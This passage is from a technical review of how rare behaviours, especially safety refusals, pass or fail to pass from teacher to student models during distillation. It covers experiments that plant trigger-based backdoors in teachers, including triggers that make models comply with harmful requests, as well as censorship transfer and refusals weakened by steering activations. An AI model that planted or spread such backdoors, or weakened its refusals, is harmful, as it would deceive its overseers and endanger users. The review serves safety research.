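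| Answers an ordinary question harmfully once in 1,000 tries | Output | Leaves it out | Carries it at roughly the right overall rate if the set is large | Gives its probability wherever the harmful reply branches off |
| Gives a fixed reply to an unusual phrase | Prompt | Carries it if the phrase is in the transfer set | Same | Same |

For the weapons request, the choice of prompts matters much more than the choice of signal. If the transfer set has no such requests, the student can still generalise from related ones, and the full distribution may help it do so. Suppose the set contains questions about household chemicals, which the teacher answers while giving a refusal a probability of 2%. That probability gives the student some evidence of where the teacher becomes cautious, whereas the teacher's top-choice text contains only helpful answers. Experiments would be needed to show whether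 a student can extend such hints to a request for a nerve agent.

The developer does not want the student to learn the harmful reply to an ordinary question, so it helps that top-choice text leaves it out. With 15,000 ordinary prompts and one sampled reply to each, the transfer set would contain about 15 harmful replies, which a developer can search for and delete. The behaviour would remain in the teacher's probabilities, because the harmful continuation still has a one-in-a-thousand chance at the branching point of every clean reply. That point may come late. If harmful and harmless replies both begin "Sure, here is", the probabilities for those words do not distinguish them.

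An unusual phrase, such as a meaningless string of characters planted during the teacher's training, does not closely resemble any ordinary prompt, so a student that has never seen it has nothing obvious to generalise from. A developer who does not know the phrase cannot add it to the transfer set. The student will therefore probably fail to learn the planted reply under all three signals, unless the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text contain some trace of it.

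### The chance that the transfer set contains the case

If a share r of prompts calls for a behaviour and the developer draws N prompts at random, the chance that none of them calls for it is (1 − r)^N, or about e^(−rN). With 15,000 prompts and a rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of such prompts is 1.5, the chance of having none is about 22%, and the chance of having exactly one is about 33%. If the set has none, both full-distribution and output-only distillation miss the case, because the teacher produces neither a reply nor probabilities for a prompt it doesn't receive. The developer would need 30,000 prompts to cut the chance of missing the case to 5%.

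Assuming a random draw can also overstate how often rare prompts appear, because developers choose transfer sets by topic. A set made entirely of mathematics problems contains no prompts that call for a refusal, however large it is. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a random draw as large as the set of about 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used for its distilled models would contain around 80 such prompts, but DeepSeek chose its prompts mainly for mathematics, code and general writing. Developers can just as easily choose prompts that raise the rate. Adding 150 weapons requests to 15,000 other prompts takes little extra work and raises their share to about 1%, a hundred times the natural rate.

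A behaviour is rare by output when its prompt is in the data but the teacher rarely responds with it. Suppose the teacher opens with a refusal 2% of the time. Top-choice text never contains the refusal. A single sampled reply misses it 98% of the time, and 100 samples all miss it 13% of the time, since 0.98^100 ≈ 0.13. The full distribution includes the 2% probability at every such prompt, without any sampling.

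These figures are for a single prompt, so they make sampled text look worse than it is. If the transfer set has 1,000 such prompts with one sampled reply each, about 20 replies will be refusals, and the chance of having none is around two in a billion. The student can therefore learn the group's overall refusal rate quite well, but it learns much less about differences within the group. If the teacher refuses 4% of the time on half of the prompts and never on the other half, sampled text still contains about 20 refusals, and the student has to learn from those few what distinguishes the two halves. Full distributions would instead give the student a separate refusal probability for each prompt.

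However, when the stored text continues with an answer, the full distribution shows only the refusal's first token. The student could learn to open with an apology 2% of the time and then continue badly, for instance by answering anyway. On-policy distillation can help, because a student that has learned the 2% will sometimes write "Sorry" itself and then receive the teacher's probabilities for the words that follow. But this happens in only about 2% of replies, and not at all if the student never writes "Sorry".

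### Transmission and retention

A student can acquire a behaviour from the teacher during distillation (transmission) or keep one it already had (retention). Many students start from models that have already had safety training, so the rate at which they refuse harmful requests after distillation does not by itself show whether they learned to refuse from the teacher.

Suppose the teacher refuses 95% of harmful requests and the distilled student refuses 60%. If the student refused none before distillation, it learned most of the teacher's behaviour. If it refused 90% before, distillation removed a third of its refusals, even though the teacher was safer than the student. An experiment has to measure the student both before and after distillation. It also needs a control student, trained on the same prompts with a teacher that lacks the behaviour, because fine-tuning on almost anything can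 change how often a model refuses.

Physicists at the China Academy of Engineering Physics have put the distinction into a formula. In *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, Du, Yi and colleagues (2026) divide prompts into ordinary and hazardous ones and replies into answers and refusals. In their model, the student's log-odds of answering a type of prompt x after distillation are its log-odds beforehand plus a term from the teacher:

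B(x) = 2 artanh[m(x) tanh γ]

Here m(x) is the teacher's probability of answering minus its probability of refusing, and γ measures how strongly training aligns the student with the teacher. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the teacher answers 98% of ordinary prompts and 5% of hazardous ones. If the student initially answers 90% of ordinary prompts and refuses 50% of hazardous ones, training raises its answer rate on ordinary prompts to 96% and its refusal rate on hazardous prompts to 71%. This increase in refusals is transmission. If the student instead starts by refusing 95% of hazardous prompts and the teacher answers 98% of all prompts, the student's refusal rate on hazardous prompts falls to 88%, which is incomplete retention.

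The formula uses the same γ for both types of prompt, as if the transfer set covered them equally well. If the transfer set contains only mathematics, the student is never trained directly on the teacher's behaviour on hazardous prompts, and the formula does not predict what will happen to the student's refusals. Du and colleagues found that their description of a single model fits published data on refusals well, but their predictions about distillation have not yet been tested.

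### What a small student has room for

A student may be too small to learn a behaviour that the transfer set shows clearly. Early evidence on what small networks lose came from image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned networks by setting a share of the weights to zero during training. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and tested them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, they tested whether accuracy had changed more or less than it had overall.

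| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

Removing half of the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but accuracy changed significantly on 170 classes. Some of these classes did better than average. Fewer did worse, but by larger margins. The pruned networks' predictions also tended to differ from the originals' on unusual or difficult images. The original networks classified only 40% of these images correctly. In a study with 85 participants, 20% of these images had wrong or inadequate labels, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the predictions that changed were for images without a clear correct label.

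Distillation can have a similar effect. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) compared image classifiers that learned partly from a teacher's probabilities with classifiers that learned only from the true labels. On ImageNet, with a teacher and student of the same size, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. The researchers attribute the harm mainly to the teacher, which was confidently wrong on many difficult classes and passed its errors on. Rarity alone did not predict which classes would lose accuracy. In a ten-class dataset where some classes had very few examples, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class by 4.4 points. The comparison students learned from true labels, not from the teacher's choices, so the experiment does not show whether training on a teacher's text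 or on its probabilities would preserve more of its rare behaviour.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains why a language model's size matters especially for rare tasks. It begins with a simplified network that learns a mixture of tasks. A feature's usefulness to this network is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much of the task the feature explains, and a network with room for N features keeps the N most useful. If a task makes up 10% of the data, a feature that explains 1% of it has a usefulness of 0.001. If a task makes up 0.01% of the data, a feature that explains all of it has a usefulness of only 0.0001, so a small network keeps the minor feature of the common task instead.

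Huang and colleagues then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with small artificial tasks, such as comparing two tokens in a made-up order. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. Small models improved briefly after each batch with rare examples, but updates from ordinary text undid the gain before the next examples arrived. The models also learned less when the researchers grouped the same total number of examples into larger, less frequent batches. For refusals, this would favour spreading the examples through the transfer set over putting them all in one block. The researchers also suggest that showing a task more often may be more efficient than using a larger model.

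More repetition does not always help. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed web text with biographies of 320,000 invented people. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of the facts after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Larger models also showed a sharp threshold. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, but reached 80% when they made up 40%. The researchers compare this to packing a knapsack. The model uses its limited capacity for whatever lowers the total loss most, and below the threshold that is always more web text. Training on a random subset of the biographies helped, because each remaining fact then appeared more often.

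A refusal is probably easier to store than these biographies, because the biographies contain over a million unrelated facts, while "decline requests for help with weapons" is one rule that covers a great many prompts. A student model's limited size should therefore impair its recall of memorised passages more than its plain refusals. It may also affect finer distinctions, such as which questions about explosives a chemistry student might reasonably ask. In a theoretical analysis of distilling a simple classifier, *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) finds that a low-capacity student learns only the part of the teacher's knowledge it can represent, so data that exposes more of that knowledge may help only larger students.

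However, a student's size is not always what limits its performance. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) looks for tasks on which small students learn better from a weaker teacher than from a stronger one, which would suggest that the stronger teacher is too hard to imitate. When it compared two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one that writes short reasoning and one that writes long reasoning, it found this pattern in only two of ten tasks.

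### Vanishing tails

Even a student with unlimited capacity can lose rare behaviour if it trains on a finite sample. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies successive generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output. It distinguishes errors caused by the limited sample from errors caused by a limited model or an imperfect training procedure. In a sample of M outputs, an event with a probability below 1/M appears less than once on average. If it does not appear, a model that fits the sample exactly gives it zero probability, and no later generation can recover it.

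Ordinary distillation is a single generation, so the danger is smaller, but developers sometimes use one student to teach the next. Suppose each model fits its sample perfectly, and a behaviour appears three times on average in the first sample. The chance of losing it in the first round is 5%. Its frequency then drifts at random from one sample to the next, and by the fifth round the chance that it has disappeared is about 39%. Full-distribution distillation avoids this particular loss at every position where the behaviour could begin, because the teacher's probabilities do not depend on which tokens it sampled.

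Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text generated by the previous one. Later generations produced more of the text to which the original model assigned the highest probability, and also some that the original would never have produced. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences, so the experiment is closer to repeated training on top-choice output than on sampled output. Keeping 10% of the original data in each round left only minor damage.

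The study started a long argument about how serious the problem is. According to *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), errors level off when developers add synthetic text to the real data instead of replacing it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that a mixture still does harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show that the disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. They found eight definitions in 28 papers, some concerned with average loss and others with rare data. They conclude that developers can easily avoid the most dramatic scenarios, but that the threat to rare data is real. A stable average loss after distillation therefore does not show that rare behaviours have survived.

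Counting rare outputs can also mislead. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained an image generator on a mixture of real clothing pictures and its own slightly altered output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. Pictures of other items had changed enough to be classified as bags, which kept the total up. Similarly, a student might refuse as often as its teacher overall, but refuse fewer weapons requests and more questions about kitchen knives.

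### Measuring a rare behaviour

A student model can lose a rare refusal with almost no increase in its average training loss. Suppose the teacher refuses with 99% probability on one prompt in 10,000, and the student's probability of refusing there falls from 99% to 1%. On that prompt, the forward KL divergence at the opening token rises from zero to 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Averaged over all prompts, the increase is about 0.00045 nats. Developers usually average over every token as well, and with replies of 200 tokens the increase is about two millionths of a nat. The methods for storing probabilities in the previous section differed in loss by 0.01 or more, which is thousands of times as much.

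Benchmark scores can be equally blind. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, objects to what he calls the retention assumption, the belief that a student which matches its teacher's main score has also kept the abilities behind it. (Wang uses "retention" for abilities that come from the teacher, which is transmission in the sense used here.) He proposes measuring each important ability on prompts chosen to test it:

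Δ = E_x[ d(φ(T, x), φ(S, x)) ]

The average is over the chosen prompts x. The function φ gives the relevant behaviour of the teacher T or the student S, such as whether it refuses, and d measures the difference between their behaviours. On a set of weapons requests, losing the refusal in the example would raise the average divergence by the full 4.5 nats. Wang cites a study of distilled programming models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% between teacher and student, which accuracy tests had missed.

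A model that never fails on such a set can still have a nonzero failure rate. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because a model with that rate would get through n trials without failing only about 5% of the time. After 300 harmful requests with no compliance, the true rate could still be 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures.

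What counts as a trial depends on the kind of rarity. If a behaviour is rare by prompt, the tester needs many different prompts, because the tester learns nothing about the others from 300 replies to one of them. Testing for behaviour that is rare by output requires sampling replies at the settings users will have. Greedy replies to 30,000 prompts could all be safe even if the model, when sampled, would comply with each request one time in fifty.

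Jones and colleagues forecast risks for larger sets of prompts than they test. They measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and use the ten highest values to fit a straight line between −ln(−ln p) and the logarithm of the number of prompts. On this line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the most dangerous in a thousand has one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. The forecast is about 0.2% for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

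They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while forecasts from a simpler statistical model were too low in 72%. The same procedure could compare a teacher and a student that both pass a small test. But it assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones, so it is unlikely to reveal a reply that depends on an unusual phrase, because the elicitation probabilities of ordinary prompts show no sign of such a reply.

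Wu and Hilton studied even rarer events. They used greedy decoding, under which a prompt either produces a given token or does not, so a token's rarity depends only on how few prompts produce it. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 in models of one to four layers, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. Simple sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero. Importance sampling, which searches for prompts that favour the token and then corrects for the bias, gave the best estimates. A second approach, which extrapolates from the model's internal activations without needing to find an example, was less accurate but still better than simple sampling.

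Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often finds no triggering prompt for the rarest tokens and so also returns zero. Their own method searches through activations in stages, each a little closer to the event. It usually did better than the older extrapolation when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer looking for lost refusals may prefer that bias. All the tests used very small models and single tokens, so estimating the chance of a whole harmful reply from a full-sized student remains much harder.

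A test of refusals also has to include harmless prompts, since a student that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful ones. In *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine the share R of ordinary prompts that a model answers and the share S of hazardous prompts that it refuses into two numbers:

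K = logit(R) + logit(S)

B = logit(R) − logit(S)

where logit(u) = ln[u/(1 − u)]. K measures how well the model tells the two types of prompt apart, and B its general readiness to answer. A student with R = 98% and S = 90% has a K of 6.1, and so does one with R = 90% and S = 98%. The second student looks safer on harmful requests, but it is only more reluctant to answer in general. In data from two published experiments, K stayed roughly constant as researchers varied the threshold at which a model refuses. The division into two types of prompt is crude, because a student may handle bomb requests perfectly and confuse medical questions with requests for poison.

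A test that relies on the wording of a refusal can also give the wrong result. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on different kinds of safety reply. Models trained on replies that gave only the reasons for declining, without a statement of refusal, wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts that look dangerous, while safety against jailbreaks stayed about the same. A test that checks only for "Sorry" would count such a model as unsafe, and exact-match scoring can miss a learned refusal that the student words differently from the teacher.

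Finally, a student that passes the test may change when users fine-tune it again, as they often do with open models. Two students can both comply with none of 300 harmful requests even though one would comply once in a thousand tries and the other once in a million. Suppose that further training on an unrelated task adds 5 to the log-odds of complying in both. The first student's compliance rate rises to about 13%, and the second's only to about 0.015%. A developer can detect the difference in advance by computing the probability of a compliant reply directly from each student's weights, or by fine-tuning a copy of each student and repeating the test.

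## Planted refusals: the same prompts under both methods

Most student models can already refuse dangerous requests, so ordinary refusals are a poor test of what a student learns from its teacher. Mansurov and colleagues therefore planted an artificial refusal in their teachers and distilled each teacher twice on the same prompts, once using its text and once using its token probabilities. This is the most direct comparison of how the two methods affect refusals.

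The planted refusal is a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a particular piece of text, called the trigger. The teacher answers a question about holiday destinations normally, but refuses the same question when it contains the trigger. This makes the refusal rare by prompt. Security researchers study backdoors because anyone who publishes a model could hide one in it. Backdoors are also convenient markers for studying distillation, because a model without one is unlikely to refuse a harmless question when the trigger appears.

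### One teacher, two signals

The team fine-tuned two teachers, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma 4 model with about 4 billion, each on about 1,000 instructions with replies. In half of the examples, the instruction contained the trigger and the reply was always the same one-sentence apology, saying that the assistant lacked the capability to follow the instruction. They repeated this with four different triggers. After fine-tuning, the teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of test prompts with the trigger and 2% to 5.5% of the same prompts without it.

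The researchers then distilled each teacher into students of two sizes. One was as large as the teacher and started from the same original weights, and the other was smaller (0.6 billion parameters for Qwen, about 2 billion for Gemma). The transfer set was 3,000 ordinary questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, and contained no examples of the planted refusal. For output-only distillation, the student trained on the teacher's replies. For full-distribution distillation, another copy of the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most probable tokens at every position of the same replies, which leaves out only tokens with probabilities below 0.1%. The researchers also repeated the experiment with 3,000 number sequences instead of the questions and replies.

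OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judged which of the students' replies were refusals. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each student refused, averaged over the four triggers.

| Student | Before distillation | Text, ordinary prompts | Probabilities, ordinary prompts | Text, numbers | Probabilities, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.9% | 2.3% | 28.3% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 10.9% | 0.8% | 7.0% |
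| Gemma 4B | 4.0% | 2.1% | 54.3% | 3.1% | 15.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 3.4% | 0.9% | 30.8% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Average | 2.2% | 1.3% | 31.0% | 2.1% | 9.9% |

The paper's main averages combine the ordinary prompts and the number sequences. Across both, students trained on text refused 1.72% of triggered prompts and students trained on probabilities refused 20.47%, compared with 2.19% for the original models. Training on text had no detectable effect on the refusal rate.

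The averages hide large differences between triggers. With the trigger that transferred best, the same-size Gemma student refused 85.5% of triggered prompts after training on probabilities and 1.5% after training on text, the same rate as before distillation. The same-size Qwen student refused 69.0% with probabilities and 3.0% with text. With the other three triggers, students trained on probabilities refused about 22% of triggered prompts on average. The students had also learned, at least roughly, to refuse only when the trigger was present. The Gemma student that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts refused only 4% when the trigger was missing.

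Smaller students learned less. With the most transferable trigger, the rate fell from 69.0% to 19.0% in the Qwen family and from 85.5% to 56.5% in the Gemma family. This may be because of their limited capacity, but they also started from different weights than the teacher, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

### Benchmark knowledge passed by both routes

In a parallel experiment with a different hidden property, the same team trained teachers on questions from two multiple-choice science tests, GPQA (graduate level) and ARC-Challenge (school level). They then distilled the teachers into students using ordinary questions or number sequences that contained no test questions. These are the students' average scores.

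| Test | Before distillation | Text, ordinary prompts | Probabilities, ordinary prompts | Text, numbers | Probabilities, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 26.3% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 29.4% | 28.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 72.7% | 75.9% | 75.2% | 75.1% | 74.7% |

Training on text passed this property to the students at least as well as training on probabilities did. The gains are modest, though, and some could be due to chance. The GPQA test has 198 questions, so five percentage points are about ten questions, and the students started close to the 25% that guessing would give. The most convincing evidence is the small Qwen student's ARC-Challenge score, which was 57.3% after training on text from the benchmark-trained teacher and 49.2% after training on text from an unmodified teacher. The Gemma students' ARC-Challenge scores barely changed.

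Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to the structure of the two properties. Training on a benchmark changes the teacher's probabilities at many positions in all kinds of text, and some of those changes alter the words it writes. A planted refusal depends on a trigger, and without the trigger the teacher's replies look almost the same as before.

### Why exact matching found nothing

The researchers first scored the students with the standard measure for this kind of backdoor, which counts a reply only if it contains the planted sentence word for word. Every distilled student scored 0.0%, with every trigger and both signals, including the student that refused 85.5% of the time according to the judge model. A developer relying on this measure would have concluded that nothing had passed from teacher to student.

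The students refused in their own words. Their replies included generic apologies, claims not to understand the question, and refusals that treated a harmless task as sensitive. In one set of 60 refusals by the larger Qwen students, 14 gave the trigger itself as the reason, for example by calling it a typing error. Such a reply looks like a sensible response to a malformed prompt, so a human auditor could easily miss it too.

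This pattern is expected, because the teacher's stored replies were ordinary answers and the student had to finish any refusal with phrases it had already learned. Mansurov and colleagues also measured the probability each student assigned to the tokens of the planted sentence on triggered prompts. The table converts their average log-probabilities into a typical probability per token.

| Student | Before distillation | Text, ordinary prompts | Probabilities, ordinary prompts |
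|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.7% | 11% | 35% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9% | 13% | 20% |
| Gemma 4B | 4% | 25% | 56% |
| Gemma 2B | 1% | 22% | 37% |

The sentence has about 20 tokens, and the students replied by greedy decoding, so an exact match requires each token to be the student's most probable next token. That is unlikely even at 56% per token. Training on text also raised the sentence's probability in all four students, which complicates the claim that text carried nothing. Part of this rise may come from fine-tuning in general. The experiment can't rule that out, because it has no students distilled from a teacher without the backdoor. But some of the planted behaviour may have passed through text without showing up in the replies.

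The judge model seems reliable enough for differences of this size. On the teachers, which do repeat the planted sentence, it agreed with exact matching to within one percentage point. It also agreed with human labels on 49 of 50 sampled replies.

### How ordinary prompts can carry a conditional behaviour

A teacher's probabilities on ordinary prompts can teach a student to react to a trigger, probably because planting the behaviour changes weights that the teacher uses for every prompt. The refusal then becomes slightly more probable on other prompts too, especially those that share something with the trigger. An invented example shows what each signal would contain.

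| | Prompts unlike the trigger | Prompts with something in common with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the transfer set | 2,400 | 600 |
| Teacher's probability of opening with a refusal | 0.01% | 1% |
| Refusals in greedy replies | 0 | 0 |
| Expected refusals with one sampled reply per prompt | 0.24 | 6 |

A student that matches the probabilities can learn from 600 prompts that a refusal becomes a hundred times more likely as a prompt gets closer to the trigger. It may then extrapolate that a refusal is likely when a prompt contains the full trigger. Greedy text shows none of this pattern, and sampled text contains about six refusals, which is very little to learn from.

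Several measurements fit this account. Planting the refusal also made the teachers refuse more of the test prompts that lacked the trigger. The Qwen teacher's refusal rate on these prompts rose from 0.5% to between 4% and 5.5%, and the Gemma teacher's rose from 1.5% to 2% or 2.5%. Overlap between the trigger and the transfer set also mattered. The trigger that produced the 85.5% result had much in common with the ordinary questions and nothing with the number sequences. When the same Gemma student learned from the teacher's probabilities on number sequences, it refused only 2.0% of triggered prompts.

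The meaning of the comparison depends on how the researchers generated the teacher's replies. If they used greedy decoding, the text might contain no sign of the behaviour however many prompts they added. If they sampled from the teacher's full distribution, training on the text and training on the probabilities have the same optimum on average, and the gap in the results would mean 3,000 samples were too few. The paper specifies sampling at a temperature of 1 for the ordinary replies in the benchmark experiment, but gives no decoding rule for the refusal experiment.

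More text may narrow the gap. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) planted a harmless conditional behaviour in a teacher, a switch from English to French, and distilled the teacher on number sequences alone. After training on the teacher's top 32 probabilities over 90,000 sequences, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts that met the condition and on none that did not. The behaviour also passed through sampled text, but that experiment used 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many. They had also created that teacher by a different method, so the factor of 50 does not measure how much more text a student needs.

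These experiments train students on text the teacher wrote. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) reports that planted behaviour passes to the student even more easily when the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

### How close the transfer set comes to the trigger

Matching the teacher's full distribution is not enough to transfer a backdoor if the transfer set contains too little information about the trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2025) used six versions of Llama 2 with backdoors from earlier studies as teachers. The trigger made these teachers comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them. The team distilled each teacher into a safe Llama 2 model of the same size by matching the teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions in which the triggers were almost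 absent.

With the trigger, the teachers complied with 10.3% to 93.3% of 300 harmful requests, but their students complied with only 0.7% to 5.7%. Without the trigger, the students complied with 1.3% to 4.3%, so hardly any of the planted behaviour had passed on. Five of the six teachers showed the behaviour only weakly, complying less than 40% of the time. But even the student of the teacher that complied with 93.3% complied with only 2.0%. The figures are averages over three runs. The study trained no students on text alone, so it does not compare the two signals.

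De Muri and colleagues then tested triggers that overlapped with the transfer set. A same-size Llama 2 student now complied with 25.3% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 5.1% when it was absent. When the researchers removed the overlapping prompts and put them back in stages, transmission rose with each addition. A harmless planted behaviour, answering in French, passed to the same kind of student much more often, at 62.8%. The student's own safety training probably made it less likely to pick up the harmful behaviour, though the two tests used different prompts.

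That resistance could also explain an apparent conflict with the results of Mansurov and colleagues, whose three less transferable triggers still produced refusals in about 22% of cases. Their students could already refuse and only had to learn to do so in response to a new trigger, whereas De Muri's students had to stop giving refusals that earlier training had made very probable. This remains a guess, because the models, transfer sets and teachers also differed.

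Training on the teacher's text passes on a planted refusal much better when the transfer set contains the trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger, to distil teachers with a planted refusal. In one version of the experiment, they compared three kinds of training using a Qwen2.5 teacher with 3 billion parameters and a student with 0.5 billion.

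| Student's training data | Triggered prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Human-written replies, plus the planted refusal on the 150 triggered prompts | About 10% |
| The teacher's text | 62% |
| The teacher's text and probabilities | 95% |

Training on text alone now transferred most of the behaviour, and adding the probabilities strengthened it. These students reproduced the planted sentence exactly because they had seen it in training, so the strict scoring that failed for Mansurov and colleagues worked here. Llama and Gemma students learned the corresponding trigger without a teacher. Training on the 150 examples, mixed with human-written replies to the other prompts, made them refuse 87% to 93% of triggered prompts.

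The small Qwen student learned more from its teacher's text than from human-written replies. Both sets contained the same 150 planted examples, so the difference must come from the other 2,850 replies. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can fit text from a related model more easily, leaving more capacity for the rare examples. The student's training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's text and about 2 on the human-written replies. If this explanation is right, a developer who adds refusals to a transfer set may get better results when the rest of the set comes from the teacher.

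Unlike Mansurov and colleagues, they also replaced the trigger with other meaningless strings and counted how often the models still refused. The Qwen teachers in the version above refused 99% of the time, and the students trained on text and probabilities 44%. These models had partly learned to refuse any prompt with something out of place. The students in Mansurov's experiment may have learned a similarly loose rule, which would fit their tendency to describe the trigger as a mistake in the prompt.

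### A censored teacher and its finance student

Chinese models that refuse or deflect politically sensitive questions allow a test outside the laboratory. Their developers trained them to do this, and the behaviour depends on the meaning of the question instead of a fixed string. In July 2026 the American company CTGT published a test of whether such censorship passes to a student. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on text about financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

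The researchers measured censorship with 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a question on a sensitive Chinese subject with a similar one about another country, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the famine in Soviet Ukraine. The pairing distinguishes a model that avoids one country's sensitive subjects from a model that is vague about all difficult history. Judge models from four American companies scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers took the difference within each pair. The average gaps on the 76 pairs about core political subjects were as follows.

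| Model | Censorship gap |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before distillation | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on the teacher's finance text | −1.39 |

The student showed no sign of the teacher's censorship. Across all 152 pairs, including politically significant economic events, the teacher's gap was 32 points and the student's was slightly smaller than the untouched model's.

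CTGT has a commercial interest in this result. It sells distilled models to financial firms, and the page that presents the study also promotes its finance models. Its founder said such firms hesitate to use anything derived from Chinese models, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. The models CTGT sells are not distilled from Chinese ones. It has released the questions, scoring code and models, so others can check the work. Semafor also notes that CTGT studied only one pair of models, did not test general safety refusals and does not explain why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT did not train a student on DeepSeek's probabilities, so the study cannot show whether doing so would have transferred more of the censorship.

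DeepSeek's own distilled models fit this pattern. *R1dacted* (2025) tested the six Qwen and Llama students on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and found censorship in only 0.15% to 0.30% of their replies. The lack of such prompts in the training text may be only part of the reason, since most of that text came from an intermediate version of R1 that may have censored less than the finished model. In a separate experiment, the researchers added 30 censored replies on one subject to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a Qwen model on the mixture. The model then censored its replies to 191 of 200 new questions on that subject, while its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly fell. As in the planted-refusal experiments, training on text passed on the behaviour once it included a few relevant examples.

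However, Arthur Conmy found a case in which censorship passed through text with almost no relevant prompts. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy trained a Llama base model on a censored Qwen model's replies to 20,000 general prompts. A classifier flagged four of the prompts as sensitive to China, and Conmy removed them. The student still denied about 35% of the documented facts in a set of test questions, compared with about 1% before training and about 44% for the teacher. Adding 660 China-related prompts with honest answers from another model lowered the student's rate to about 5%.

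Two differences between the studies could explain their opposite results. CTGT's student had already been post-trained and had its own way of answering political questions, while Conmy's had no established way of answering anything and may have learned the teacher's whole outlook. CTGT's transfer set was also narrow, whereas general prompts touch on politics, history and government in many places. Conmy mentions follow-up work suggesting that general political content may be responsible.

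### From planted refusals to natural ones

Like a planted refusal, a safety-trained model's refusals appear on few prompts, but they depend on a broad category of requests and may affect how the model writes in general. Evidence suggests that text can sometimes carry such broader changes. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), the researchers weakened the refusals of ordinary chat models by altering their internal activations as they wrote. These teachers answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts with greedy decoding, and the researchers trained fresh copies of the same models on the answers. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests at the strongest setting.

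| Model | Weakened teacher | Student trained on its text | Student trained on the normal teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 60% | 6% |

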